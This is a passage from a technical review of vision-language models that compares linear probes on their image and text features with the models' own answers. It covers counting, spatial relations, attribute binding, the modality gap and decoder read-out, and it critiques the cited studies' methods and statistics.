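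Two pairs of models share an image encoder, which makes them easier to compare. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same frozen encoder as this version of CLIP. LLaVA-1.5's answers scored 32.0 points higher than CLIP's matching on counting and 50.2 points lower on breeds and species. The encoder's weights are the same in both models, so they cannot explain these differences, or why the two encoder probes differ by 2.1 points on dogs and 2.8 on birds. The probe scores might differ because of the layer that supplied the vectors, since LLaVA reads the next-to-last one. Because probe scores differed by almost 3 points with the same encoder, smaller differences between other models' probes are poor evidence that one encoder is better.

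BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also share an encoder, and their encoder probes agree within 0.7 points on every test. InstructBLIP has a different language model and additional training on instructions. Its answers scored 82.0% on counting, against BLIP-2's 25.0%, but 4.3 points lower than BLIP-2's on breeds and species. The changes after the encoder thus greatly improved counting but did not help with breeds and species.

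A faulty language decoder could explain the gaps of at most four of the seven models, although it is Chandhok and colleagues' main explanation for the substantial drop on counting. CLIP has no language decoder, yet its gap of 44.5 points is more than three times LLaVA-1.5's. ALBEF's gap is 38.1 points, and its scoring method uses no decoder either.

Comparing a model's probe with its own response keeps the encoder constant. Only the probe learned from labelled pictures of the task, so it should score higher than the response for the three matching models, and the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. CLIP's gap is 2.9 points on common objects and 44.5 on counting, with the same encoder and type of probe for both.

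On the 400 bird pictures, CoCa's matching score was 3.5 points higher than CLIP's, a difference of 14 pictures. With so few pictures, each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the difference may be chance. The counting test has 2,160 scenes, so its margin is about 2 points, far smaller than the 28.0-point difference between the two models.

### Whether captioning explains CoCa's lead in counting

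Image-text matching gave the correct count in 77.0% of scenes with CoCa and 49.0% with CLIP, although the probe on CoCa's encoder scored slightly lower than the one on CLIP's. CoCa's lead must therefore come mainly from how it pools the image vectors, maps them to the shared space or represents the captions.

The captioning loss could have improved CoCa's caption vectors. A captioner has to predict the word "two" to write "two cats". CoCa's captioning layers build on the same lower text layers that produce the caption vector for matching, so training those layers to help predict number words might make the vectors for "two cats" and "three cats" easier to tell apart. CLIP's contrastive training requires the model to distinguish numbers only when captions in the same batch differ in little else.

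The comparison can't test this explanation, because CoCa and CLIP also differ in training data, resolution and pooling. CoCa scored 3.3 points higher than CLIP on breeds and species, but 0.7 lower on common objects and 3.7 lower on spatial relations. ALBEF was trained to predict hidden words in captions, which should sometimes include number words, yet its matching scored only 40.0% on counting. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because ALBEF's smaller encoder and training set may explain the low score. In Yu and colleagues' own experiment, adding a captioning loss raised matching accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point, but they did not test counting. A fair test would compare the counting accuracy of a contrastive model and a CoCa-style model trained on the same pairs, with the same encoder and pooling.

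Averaging the scores by family would not help either, because Chandhok and colleagues classify CoCa inconsistently, and its placement determines which family ranks higher on counting. If CoCa is grouped with BLIP-2 as an encoder-decoder model, the two have an average response score of 51.0%, compared with 44.5% for the contrastive models, CLIP and ALBEF. If CoCa is classed as contrastive, as it is in their description of the prompts, the contrastive average rises to 55.3% and BLIP-2 is left alone with 25.0%.

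### Later comparisons with fewer differences

Studies from 2026 control some of these differences. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) tests how models interpret documents, with yes-or-no tasks for both the probe and the response. The model has to answer 1 or 0, so neither a long list of options nor an unusual class name can lower its score. The study defines the gap as

Gap = max over layers l of A_LP(l) − A_resp

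where A_LP(l) is the accuracy of a linear probe on layer l of the language model and A_resp is the accuracy of the responses. Both accuracies concern the same task, which is an improvement. But if the researcher picks the best layer on the test examples, the maximum also picks up lucky results, and the gap comes out slightly too large.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the layer on separate development data. It uses the same kind of probe for every task and model, and calibrates each model's scores for the four answer options before the comparison. When the task was to find an exact copy of a synthetic squiggle in another image, the probe led by 15 to 25 points in five of the six models. On two tests of matching points in real pictures, it led by at most 2.6 points and sometimes trailed. The paper argues that a gap caused by the probe's extra capacity would appear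 in every task. The difference between tasks rules out a constant advantage for probes, but labels could still help the probe more on one task than on another.

The gap persists in recent models. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compares how well probes and generated answers rate the quality of photographs, using rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order. For Gemma 4 E2B, the best probe on the image encoder scored 0.905 and the answers 0.538. For the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 0.913 and 0.787. On a second set of pictures, however, probes fitted to the first set did not do significantly better than the answers for any of three Qwen models, and did significantly worse for two. Some of the probes' lead on the first set therefore came from learning how people had rated that collection.

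### The reversal on spatial relations

On spatial relations, the encoder probes of all seven models scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63.0% of the questions correctly with its smaller decoder and 74.0% with its larger one. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the image encoder loses spatial information, and that LLaVA-1.5 makes up for some of the loss through relevant training data. They point out that about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerns spatial arrangement, compared with 0.2% of LAION-2B, a set of image-text pairs.

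This conclusion about the encoder does not follow, because the information behind LLaVA's correct answers must be in the projected patch vectors. The decoder receives only these vectors and the question. Training can teach it what "left" means and how to find it in the vectors, but not where the dog is in a new picture. The text-only score of 25.6% shows that the questions do not reveal the answers. By Fano's inequality, 74.0% accuracy on four equally common relations requires at least 0.76 of the 2 bits needed to identify the relation.

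The choice of layer does not explain why the probe scored lower than the decoder. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, the probe on the projection layer's output, which is exactly what the decoder receives, scored 49.0%, while the decoder scored 74.0% from the same vectors. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder stayed frozen during training, so the instruction data could not have added spatial information to it. That information was already in CLIP's encoder, even though CLIP's own image-text matching scored only 31.0%.

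The training-data explanation also has weaknesses. LAION-2B is the training set of OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, but LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's encoder, which was trained on a different dataset. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-NEXT scored only 37.6% because a smaller share of its training data, about 26%, was spatial. That may have contributed, but the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 were trained on the same data and their scores differ by 11.0 points. No experiment in the paper varies only the share of spatial examples.

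### Why the spatial probes may stop at 50%

The probe and LLaVA had different tasks. Suppose a picture shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right. The answer is "left" if the question is where the dog is relative to the cat, and "right" if the question is where the cat is relative to the dog. LLaVA received the question, but the probe had to predict a single label from the image features alone.

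The PaintSkills labels follow this pattern. In the templates that Cho and colleagues used, the relation always describes one named object relative to the other, as in "a dog is left of a cat". If both orders are equally common and nothing in the picture reveals which object the label describes, then for any side-by-side scene

P(left | picture) = P(right | picture) = 1/2

The same holds for "above" and "below" when one object is over the other. A classifier that always recognised whether the objects were side by side or one above the other would still have to guess between two labels, so it would score 50%. No image-only classifier could do better, however flexible the classifier or good the encoder.

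The size of the dataset suggests that both orders are equally common. PaintSkills has 15 objects, four relations and three text templates for spatial scenes. Taking every ordered pair of objects, including pairs of the same kind, gives

15 × 15 × 4 × 3 = 2,700

This is the number of test scenes, and the training set is exactly five times as large. The match suggests that the scenes follow this design but doesn't prove it. The simulator might also place the described object in a characteristic position, which a probe could learn to recognise.

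The encoder probes' scores on spatial relations fit a ceiling of 50% well. The probes ranged from 78.1% to 96.6% on counting, but their spatial relations scores were all within 3.5 points of one another. ALBEF's encoder, by far the weakest at counting, scored almost the same as CLIP's on spatial relations. With 2,700 test scenes, chance could move a score about 2 points from a true accuracy of 50%, which is enough to explain every encoder score above 50%.

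One score, the 57.0% reached by the probe on InstructBLIP's projection layer, exceeds the ceiling by too much to be chance. Unlike BLIP-2, InstructBLIP can feed the words of the question into its Q-Former, so the projected vectors may contain information about which object the question concerns. Chandhok and colleagues do not state whether they included the question when they extracted these vectors. If they did not, the score would count against the hypothesis.

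Averaging could produce the same 50%, even for a probe with a fixed question. Suppose each object's patch vector were simply the sum of a code for the object and a code for its position. The two possible side-by-side scenes would then give the same total:

(dog + left) + (cat + right) = (cat + left) + (dog + right)

The average would distinguish side-by-side scenes, which contain "left" and "right", from vertical ones, which contain "above" and "below", but it would lose which object was where. A decoder that reads the separate vectors would still have that information. Real encoders mix information among patches, so their averages may keep some of it.

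*Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also locates spatial information in the relations between patches. A language model measured these relations in the features of three encoders and wrote a report. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B on questions about several views of a scene from 34.4% to 39.5%. With CLIP's features alone, the gain was only 1.2 points, so the result is stronger evidence about the other encoders than about CLIP.

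A linear probe would also struggle if a researcher added the question to its input. The answer is "left" when the question asks about the object on the left. Checking this, like deciding whether two numbers match in the earlier example, requires combining the inputs nonlinearly, which a decoder can do but a linear probe cannot.

If the probe stops at 50% because it recognises only the axis, it should often confuse "left" with "right" and "above" with "below", but rarely "left" with "above". The paper does not report these errors, which would be a quick test of this explanation. To test whether the ceiling comes from the missing question or from averaging, a researcher could train one probe for each ordered pair of objects, such as "dog relative to cat", and compare averaged features with learned pooling. A clear rise above 50% with averaged features would suggest that the missing question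 is the cause, while a rise only with learned pooling would suggest averaging. *SpaRRTa* (2026) uses a similar design, training a separate probe for each set of three objects and comparing averaging with two kinds of learned pooling.

Experiments inside newer models confirm that image vectors carry the objects' positions but not the question. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, reversed the correct answer either by swapping the objects in the picture or by asking about the other object. They then copied internal vectors from the model's run on the original input into its run on the changed one. Copying all the image vectors restored the original answer in nearly every case when the objects had been swapped, but had almost no effect when only the question had changed. The image comes before the question in these models, and each vector can use only what precedes it. Changing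 only the question therefore leaves the image vectors identical, so a probe on them cannot recover which object the question is about.

These experiments included only pairs that the models answered correctly, and the questions had two options instead of four. But five of the ten models that Song and colleagues tested answered every question about synthetic scenes correctly, including both versions of each pair.

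Other probes extract positions from image features with high accuracy. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), linear probes recovered the coordinates of data points from the image encoders of three newer models with 100% accuracy. *Sophon* (2026) reports 85% to 97% accuracy for linear probes on frozen CLIP features in its own spatial tasks, compared with 41% to 48% for LLaVA-NEXT's answers. Accuracy for position was highest at the fifth to seventh layers and declined towards the end of the encoder. A probe on the final output can therefore underestimate what an encoder represents about position, apart from any effect of a missing question.

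*Sophon* also describes a reversal like the one on PaintSkills. On BLINK, a set of visual questions, a model's answers beat a linear probe on its own encoder. The paper attributes this to questions such as "is the car beneath the cat?", which name the objects and let the model rely on what it has learned from text. On PaintSkills, the blind score of 25.6% means that such knowledge can give almost no help. Naming the objects still gives the model an advantage there, because it specifies which of the two positions to report.

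## Why contrastive models hold information that matching misses

CLIP often fails to tell "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Linking attributes to the right objects is called binding, and a model that ignores it is called a bag-of-words model because it treats a caption as an unordered set of words. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ARO tests to measure this behaviour. A small CLIP model scored about 60% on ARO's attribute and relation tests, where guessing gives 50%.

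Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption for 5,000 COCO photographs and had CLIP find a correct caption for each picture. Its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 34.1%, a loss of about a third of its correct answers, though they call such losses marginal. On ARO's word-order test with COCO captions, CLIP scored 46%, compared with 20% for guessing. "Bag of words" is therefore an approximate description of CLIP, since most of its matching depends on which words occur but some depends on their order.

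Matching may fail because the encoders lose the binding and give both arrangements nearly the same vector. It may also fail because each encoder preserves the binding, but along directions that do not correspond to the other encoder's. A matching score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

### Probing each encoder on its own

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested the encoders separately in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. They generated 5,000 CLEVR scenes, each with two different shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder) in any of eight colours. CLIP had to choose between the true caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. Guessing gives 50%, and CLIP scored 58% on the test scenes and 49% on the training scenes. It scored 50% on PUG:SPARE, which has photorealistic scenes with two coloured animals.

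They then trained one linear probe per shape to predict that shape's colour. The cube probe, for example, has to output "red" for a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, and "blue" when the colours are swapped. Averaged over the shapes, the probes scored 96% on image vectors and 100% on text vectors. For the animal scenes, the scores were 95% and 100%. Each probe was trained on one fixed question, unlike the spatial probes in the seven-model comparison.

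Of the 192 possible combinations of two coloured shapes, Koishigarina and colleagues kept 19 for validation and 19 for testing, so the test scenes contained combinations that were not used in training. A probe might be trained on a brown cube beside a blue sphere and then tested on a brown cube beside a red cylinder. It could not succeed by memorising whole scenes, although brown cubes had appeared in its training data.

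### How much of the probe score requires binding

Koishigarina and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%. That baseline is too low. Suppose a probe can read which colours a scene contains but not which object has which. In one scene out of eight, both objects have the same colour and the probe is always right. In the others, it has to guess between two colours, so its expected accuracy is

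1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.5625

CLIP's 96% is still far above 56%, so the image vectors do carry binding.

A control experiment makes this result harder to interpret. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders of the same design, starting from random weights, to predict all the colours in a scene without linking them to shapes. Colour probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. Both scores exceed 56%, the text score by a wide margin, although the researchers conclude that bag-of-words models lack the structure that binding needs. The training did not reward the encoders for binding colours to shapes, but it did not force them to discard that information either.

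*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, includes a model labelled "Random", which appears to be an untrained network. Probes reached 90% on animal-scene vectors reconstructed from its output, compared with 98% for CLIP. The binding in CLIP's vectors therefore need not come from its training.

### Crowded scenes and visual search

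As the number of objects rose from two to ten, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that objects stay separate in text because each has its own words, whereas objects in a picture can overlap.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure binding as the mutual information, in bits, between a vector and a list of which objects are present, for example a red square but no blue square. In the vision transformers they tested, the class token held less than half of this information, while the full set of patch vectors held almost all of it. If CLIP's encoder behaves the same way, its matching cannot use much of the binding information in a crowded scene, because it starts from the class token. The binding information in the class token was also largely quadratic,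 so a probe needs products of pairs of the token's values to read it. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes may still have done so well because their scenes had only two objects and each probe targeted one of them.

Their visual search test used far more objects. Each scene contained green spheres and red cubes, and half of the scenes also contained one red sphere, which shared its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres. Linear classifiers trained on 800 pictures detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while caption matching stayed at chance. Classifiers on an untrained encoder also stayed at chance, so here CLIP's training did make the information easier to extract.

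A linear classifier could pass the test without using binding, by subtracting the number of cubes from the number of red objects. The difference is zero without the red sphere and one with it. Detecting that difference in a scene of 35 objects would take very precise counts, so binding is the more likely explanation.

### A linear map that repairs matching

If both encoders preserve binding in different directions, a linear map from one set of directions to the other should improve matching. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a square matrix A that changes the caption vector t before CLIP compares it with the image vector u:

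score = u · (At)

They kept both encoders frozen and trained only the 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers in A. Training started from the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and used CLIP's contrastive loss with a swapped caption added for each picture.

With the matrix, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR scenes and from 50% to 94% on the animal scenes. The matrix does not take the picture as input, so it cannot add information about it. CLIP's vectors already contained the information needed for matching, but the image and text vectors were poorly aligned.

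The probes' weights are further evidence of the same fault. On CLEVR, the weights of the image and text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 before the map was applied and 0.75 after. For the animal scenes, the similarity rose from 0.09 to 0.65.

Uselis and colleagues' later results help to explain why one matrix is enough. They found that the vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of two object vectors. Such sums accounted for about 80% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors on CLEVR, and about 90% in its text vectors. CLEVR has only 3 × 8 = 24 coloured shapes. If A sends the text vector of each coloured shape to the matching image vector, then

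A(t_red cube + t_blue sphere) = At_red cube + At_blue sphere ≈ u_red cube + u_blue sphere

The map then also works for new pairs of familiar objects, but it cannot place a brown cube if training included none. In a test where some colour-shape combinations never occurred in training, the map scored 1.29%, compared with 0.25% for fine-tuning CLIP itself in an earlier study.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's encoders have no simple common rule for building an object vector from a colour and a shape, and that CLIP in effect memorises the combinations. Small models they trained from scratch on enough combinations learned a rule that multiplies the concepts together and extends to new objects, so a model with two separate encoders can avoid memorising combinations.

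### Why training leaves the encoders unaligned

CLIP's loss for a picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the picture's own caption among all the captions in the batch. A random batch of web captions rarely contains two that use the same words in a different order. For a picture of a horse eating grass, recognising a horse and grass is usually enough to find the right caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that contrastive training therefore does little to make models learn word order and composition. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes suggest a narrower version of the argument, in which the image and text encoders do learn binding but training does not push them to represent it in the same way.

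If a batch contains a swapped caption and the model gives it the same similarity to the image as the true caption, the true caption's probability p cannot exceed 1/2, so the loss cannot fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training can reduce the loss further only by giving the true caption a higher similarity than the swapped one.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO in two ways. With ordinary captions, its word-order score fell from 46% to 36%. With swapped captions and similar-looking photographs added to each batch, it rose to 86%. They call the second model NegCLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map allows the same comparison with frozen encoders:

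| Small CLIP model | ARO attributes | ARO relations | ARO word order (COCO) | SugarCrepe, exchanged words | ImageNet matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63% | 63% | 48% | 62% | 56% |
| Linear map, ordinary captions | 64% | 59% | 32% | 69% | – |
| Linear map, swapped captions added | 69% | 82% | 81% | 74% | 46% |
| NegCLIP | 71% | 81% | 86% | 75% | 53% |

The two maps have the same number of weights, but only the one trained with swapped captions improves much on ARO, which supports the incentive argument. On CLEVR, the map reached 95% even without added swapped captions. This is also consistent with that argument, because CLEVR has only 192 combinations, so an ordinary batch often contains the swapped caption as the true caption of another picture.

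Some of the gain on real photographs may not come from better binding. Many swapped captions are odd sentences, such as "The horse is drinking the grass", and they never match a training picture. A model can therefore lower the loss by giving odd sentences a low similarity to every picture. SugarCrepe's wrong captions sound more natural, and training with swapped captions improved results on them by only 5 points over ordinary training, compared with 49 points on word order. A model can't use this shortcut on CLEVR, where "blue cube and red sphere" is as normal a caption as "red cube and blue sphere". The improvement on CLEVR is therefore better evidence of aligned binding than the large gains on ARO.

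The map also made ordinary classification worse. Matching accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46% when Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map on COCO, and to 51% when they trained it on web captions. The image vectors did not change, so the linear probe stayed at 75%, and its lead over matching grew from 19 to 29 points with the COCO-trained map. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) argues that training centred on concepts can improve composition without swapped captions and without this kind of drop in accuracy.

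### Counting and the text encoder

The incentive argument applies to numbers too, because captions that differ only in a number rarely compete in the same batch. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) creates this competition deliberately. For each picture in a set with reliable counts, the method adds a copy of the caption with a wrong number, and trains CLIP on

L = L_CLIP + λ L_count

L_count = −(1/N) Σ_k ln [exp(u_k · t_k) / (exp(u_k · t_k) + exp(u_k · t′_k))]

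Here u_k is the vector for picture k, t_k is the vector for its true caption, and t′_k is the vector for a copy of that caption with the wrong number. The two captions differ only in the number, so recognising the objects alone does not lower L_count. The ordinary loss does not include the wrong captions, and λ sets how much they affect training. Since L_count depends on both encoders, better counting after such training would not show which encoder had caused the earlier errors. CLIP's high probe score on counting suggests that the image encoder needed less correction than the text encoder.

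The text encoder may lose the numbers in a caption before matching starts. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model, T5, to reconstruct captions from a text encoder's single output vector. T5 reproduced 28.5% of captions exactly from the vectors of a large CLIP model. It reproduced 92.9% from those of an encoder trained for the purpose, so a single vector can hold the information in these captions.

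That average excludes captions with numbers, which were much harder. T5 recovered 3.0% of captions like "two cats" from CLIP's vectors, and none like "two cats and four dogs". These figures understate what the vectors hold, because only a perfect copy counts. T5 sometimes turned "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which counts as a failure even though the number is right.

T5 also recovered only 23.6% of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog", although Koishigarina and colleagues' text probes identified colours with 100% accuracy. The probes had a much easier task because they chose among eight colours in captions that all followed one pattern, while T5 had to write a whole caption with an open vocabulary.

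Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word to test whether matching errors are linked to information missing from CLIP's text vectors. When T5 could reconstruct neither caption of a pair from those vectors, CLIP failed to pick the right photograph for both captions 96% of the time. When T5 reconstructed both, CLIP still failed 59% of the time. They conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary for good matching but not sufficient. The 96% figure shows a correlation, and words such as "left" may be hard for both the text and image encoders. When T5 reconstructed both captions, the text vectors held the needed distinction, so those failures must come from the image encoder or the alignment between images and text.

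### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, and named this separation the modality gap. They trace it to the random starting weights, which confine each encoder's output to a different narrow cone, and to contrastive training, which keeps the cones apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even without these starting conditions, and attributes it to the contrastive loss itself. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) instead attributes the gap to an imbalance of information between images and captions.

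The gap looks like an obvious reason for poor matching, but a simple shift cannot explain the failures on binding and spatial relations. Suppose the gap adds the same vector g to every image vector u. The comparison between two captions becomes

(t₁ − t₂) · (u + g) = (t₁ − t₂) · u + (t₁ − t₂) · g

The last term is a constant bias towards one caption, which could push accuracy down to 50%. But if the caption stays fixed and CLIP chooses between two pictures, g cancels:

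t · (u₁ + g) − t · (u₂ + g) = t · (u₁ − u₂)

CLIP does poorly at choosing pictures, though it should do well if the shift were the cause. In Kamath and colleagues' test of whether one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP chose the correct picture for both captions in 4% of cases and the correct caption for both pictures in 8%, while guessing would give 25% on each.

On CLEVR, the linear map slightly widened the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector (the modality gap), yet accuracy rose by 37 points. *Two Effects, One Trigger* finds that other factors usually affect performance more than the gap does. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts to narrow the gap after training that could make performance worse.

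### Whether one cosine score can represent binding

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is geometric and that no amount of training can solve it. According to their proof, a space that uses cosine similarity cannot represent both the content of pictures and the binding of attributes. The proof first derives that the vector for a picture of two objects x and y points in the same direction as the sum of their separate vectors. It then assumes that making an object red moves its vector towards the text vector for "red" by an amount p, whatever the object is. With a second attribute b, which moves vectors by q, the two arrangements have the same sum:

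(x + pa) + (y + qb) = (x + qb) + (y + pa)

The proof's weak point is its assumption about attributes. Kang and colleagues' conditions require only that a picture of a red car be closer to "red" than a picture of a black car is. The vector for a red car could also have a part specific to red cars, and then the sums for two swapped scenes would differ. The proof allows for random noise but not for a systematic part like this. CLIP's vectors do not fit the assumption, because identical vectors for swapped scenes would limit the colour probes to 56%, and the probes score higher. Uselis and colleagues likewise conclude that one space can support recognition of both concepts and objects.

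Kang and colleagues also conclude that re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot help. The linear map's results contradict this for binding, but the evidence for spatial relations is mixed. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic scenes, it scored 25.5% on What'sUp, a spatial test with four options, which is about what guessing would give. Koishigarina and colleagues used a linear map to raise CLIP's score on What'sUp from 31% to 54%, but they trained the map on half of that dataset and tested it on the other half. A map can therefore extract some spatial information, though perhaps only for pictures similar to its training examples.

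Kang and colleagues instead compare every text token with every image patch and train a small network to score the resulting grid. This raised accuracy on What'sUp from 30.5% to 63.7%. The gain does not prove that the cosine score caused the lower accuracy, because the new method also uses the patch vectors, which may contain information that the class token lacks.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection to linear maps in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They prove that a linear map can send one set of concept vectors exactly onto another only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. If "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" for text vectors, the same must hold for the average image vectors of these concepts. In their tests, text encoders placed the right concept among the ten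 nearest for more than 75% of such analogies, while image encoders did so for less than 45%. They attribute the mismatch to the data, because pictures and words convey different information, and expect it to persist in larger models.

*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) had emphasised the similarity instead. On an index where 1 means the same structure, a separately trained image encoder and text encoder scored 0.72 on COCO pictures and their captions, and 0.01 when the pairs were shuffled randomly. The two findings are compatible, because structures can be similar enough to match many pictures with captions without an exact map between them.

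Gideoni and colleagues' theorem does not rule out the repair on CLEVR either, because the vectors for 24 coloured shapes can all be linearly independent in a space of 768 dimensions, leaving no linear relations for the map to preserve. A map for the whole vocabulary of web captions has to satisfy far more constraints with the same number of weights. This may be why aligning binding on COCO reduced ImageNet matching by 10 points, although the narrow range of COCO's captions could also be responsible.

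## Why encoder-decoder models fail to state what their features hold

A language decoder can use visual features far more flexibly than CLIP's cosine score can, yet its answers are often wrong where a linear probe succeeds. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the encoder misses the visual detail. Others think the detail is lost or becomes unreadable on the way to the decoder. Still others think it reaches the decoder's last layers, but the decoder does not express it in the answer.

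### Pictures that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that the encoder misses detail. They searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, does not (cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2). They found a visible difference in each of 150 such pairs and wrote questions about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model gets a point only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing gives 25%.

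People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP scored below 25%, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people.

To link these errors to the encoder, Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP's image-text matching on 15 pairs per pattern. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But each correlation is based on only nine points, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 would run from about 0.07 to 0.93.

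CLIP's matching score also depends on the text encoder and the captions, so a low score does not mean that the visual features lack the detail. The CLIP version that LLaVA-1.5 uses matched only 20% of the counting pairs correctly, but in the seven-model comparison, a probe on its image encoder gave the right count in 93.5% of simple scenes.

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart when scaled to length 1, and a decoder could use that difference if its direction is consistent. All CLIP image vectors lie in a narrow cone, which raises the similarity of every pair. LLaVA also receives the patch vectors rather than the single vector that CLIP compares, so two pictures that are nearly identical in CLIP's matching can still give LLaVA clearly different inputs.

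Tong and colleagues found more direct evidence by training versions of LLaVA on weighted sums of CLIP and DINOv2 features. As the share of DINOv2 rose to 75%, answers about the confusing pairs improved, but the models became worse at following instructions. Training was the same for every version, so the features must have caused the improvement. The details that distinguish the pairs are therefore easier for the decoder to use in DINOv2's features, though CLIP's features may also contain them. The test also favours DINOv2 because the researchers chose pairs that DINOv2 tells apart.

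### Object names that are rare in the training data

When these models name objects, most of the loss in accuracy occurs after the encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors that the last layer of LLaVA-1.5's decoder produces for a picture and an open question about it. The probes reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own features. LLaVA's answers reached only 47.6%, even with the most favourable scoring method. Accuracy drops by about 8 points between the encoder and the decoder's last layer, and by about 30 more between that layer and the answer.

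The size of the second drop depends on the training data. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name occurs in LLaVA's training data. LLaVA's accuracy was 82.7% for classes named more than 10,000 times and 3.0% for those named fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes did not correlate with these counts, so the rare classes are not simply harder to recognise. Strict scoring may explain part of the pattern, because a model that answers "dog" for a rare breed gets no credit.

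Researchers tested the effect of data directly by training only LLaVA's projection layer, using ImageNet's labelled pictures and having the model write their class names. Accuracy rose to 85.7%, about the same as the classifier on CLIP's features. The decoder's weights had not changed, so it could already produce the right names when it received suitable vectors, which the original projection layer had not learned to supply.

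But the new projection layer was trained on up to 1.28 million labelled pictures, so it had the same advantage as a probe. It may have learned much of the classification itself, so that the vectors it passed to the decoder nearly gave the answer. The result shows what the whole path can do after training, but not how close the original vectors were to being readable.

LLaVA can also learn to name classes from captions that mention them. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on such captions, it reached 85.4% on Stanford Cars, compared with 90.4% after training on classification questions. Chandhok and colleagues also attribute poor results on fine-grained classes to the training data. They found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples, or about 1,100, concern dog breeds.

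Better recognition also helps models answer other questions about an object. Zhang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that require first recognising an object, such as which region a pictured guinea pig comes from. Adding ImageNet to LLaVA's usual training data raised its score from 38.0% to 49.8%. Giving the original model the object's name raised its score to 55.9%, so the remaining errors must come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score to 30.6%, because the model lost other abilities.

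### Two different results for LLaVA's decoder output

The 77.1% seems to conflict with the seven-model comparison, in which a probe on the output of the same LLaVA-1.5 decoder scored 25.9% on dogs and 34.1% on birds, even though each test had only 15 options.

The two studies probed different tokens. Each layer of a decoder has one vector for every token of the picture, the question and the answer. Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors of the picture and the question, or used only the last token of the question. Chandhok and colleagues describe averaging the vectors of the answer's tokens, which are computed after the model has chosen those tokens. If LLaVA has written "terrier" for a beagle, the vector for that token starts from the embedding of "terrier" and mainly serves to predict the next token. A probe on it would largely recover the wrong answer, which would explain why these probes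 scored close to the generated text.

The last token of the question gave 76.9% by itself, so the high score does not depend on averaging in the picture's vectors. This token matters because the decoder computes the first word of the answer from it. If h is the token's final vector and e_w is the vector of output weights for word w, the most probable word is the one with the highest

e_w · h

apart from a rescaling of h that treats every word alike. This has the same form as CLIP's caption matching, so the same inequality applies. If every class name began with a different token, the best linear probe on h would be at least as accurate as the decoder's own choice.

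The studies also differ in their prompts and labels. Chandhok and colleagues listed the options and asked for one word, while Zhang and colleagues asked an open question. The bird probe had only about 33 labelled pictures per species, but Zhang and colleagues' probe scored 82.8% on Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models and about 40 labelled pictures of each, so a shortage of labels is an unlikely explanation.

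A control result from Chandhok and colleagues raises further doubt about their decoder probes. With shuffled labels, the probe on LLaVA-NEXT's decoder scored 9.0% on counting, where guessing gives 25%. Chance cannot plausibly produce a score that low over 2,160 test scenes, so the features or the procedure may be faulty.

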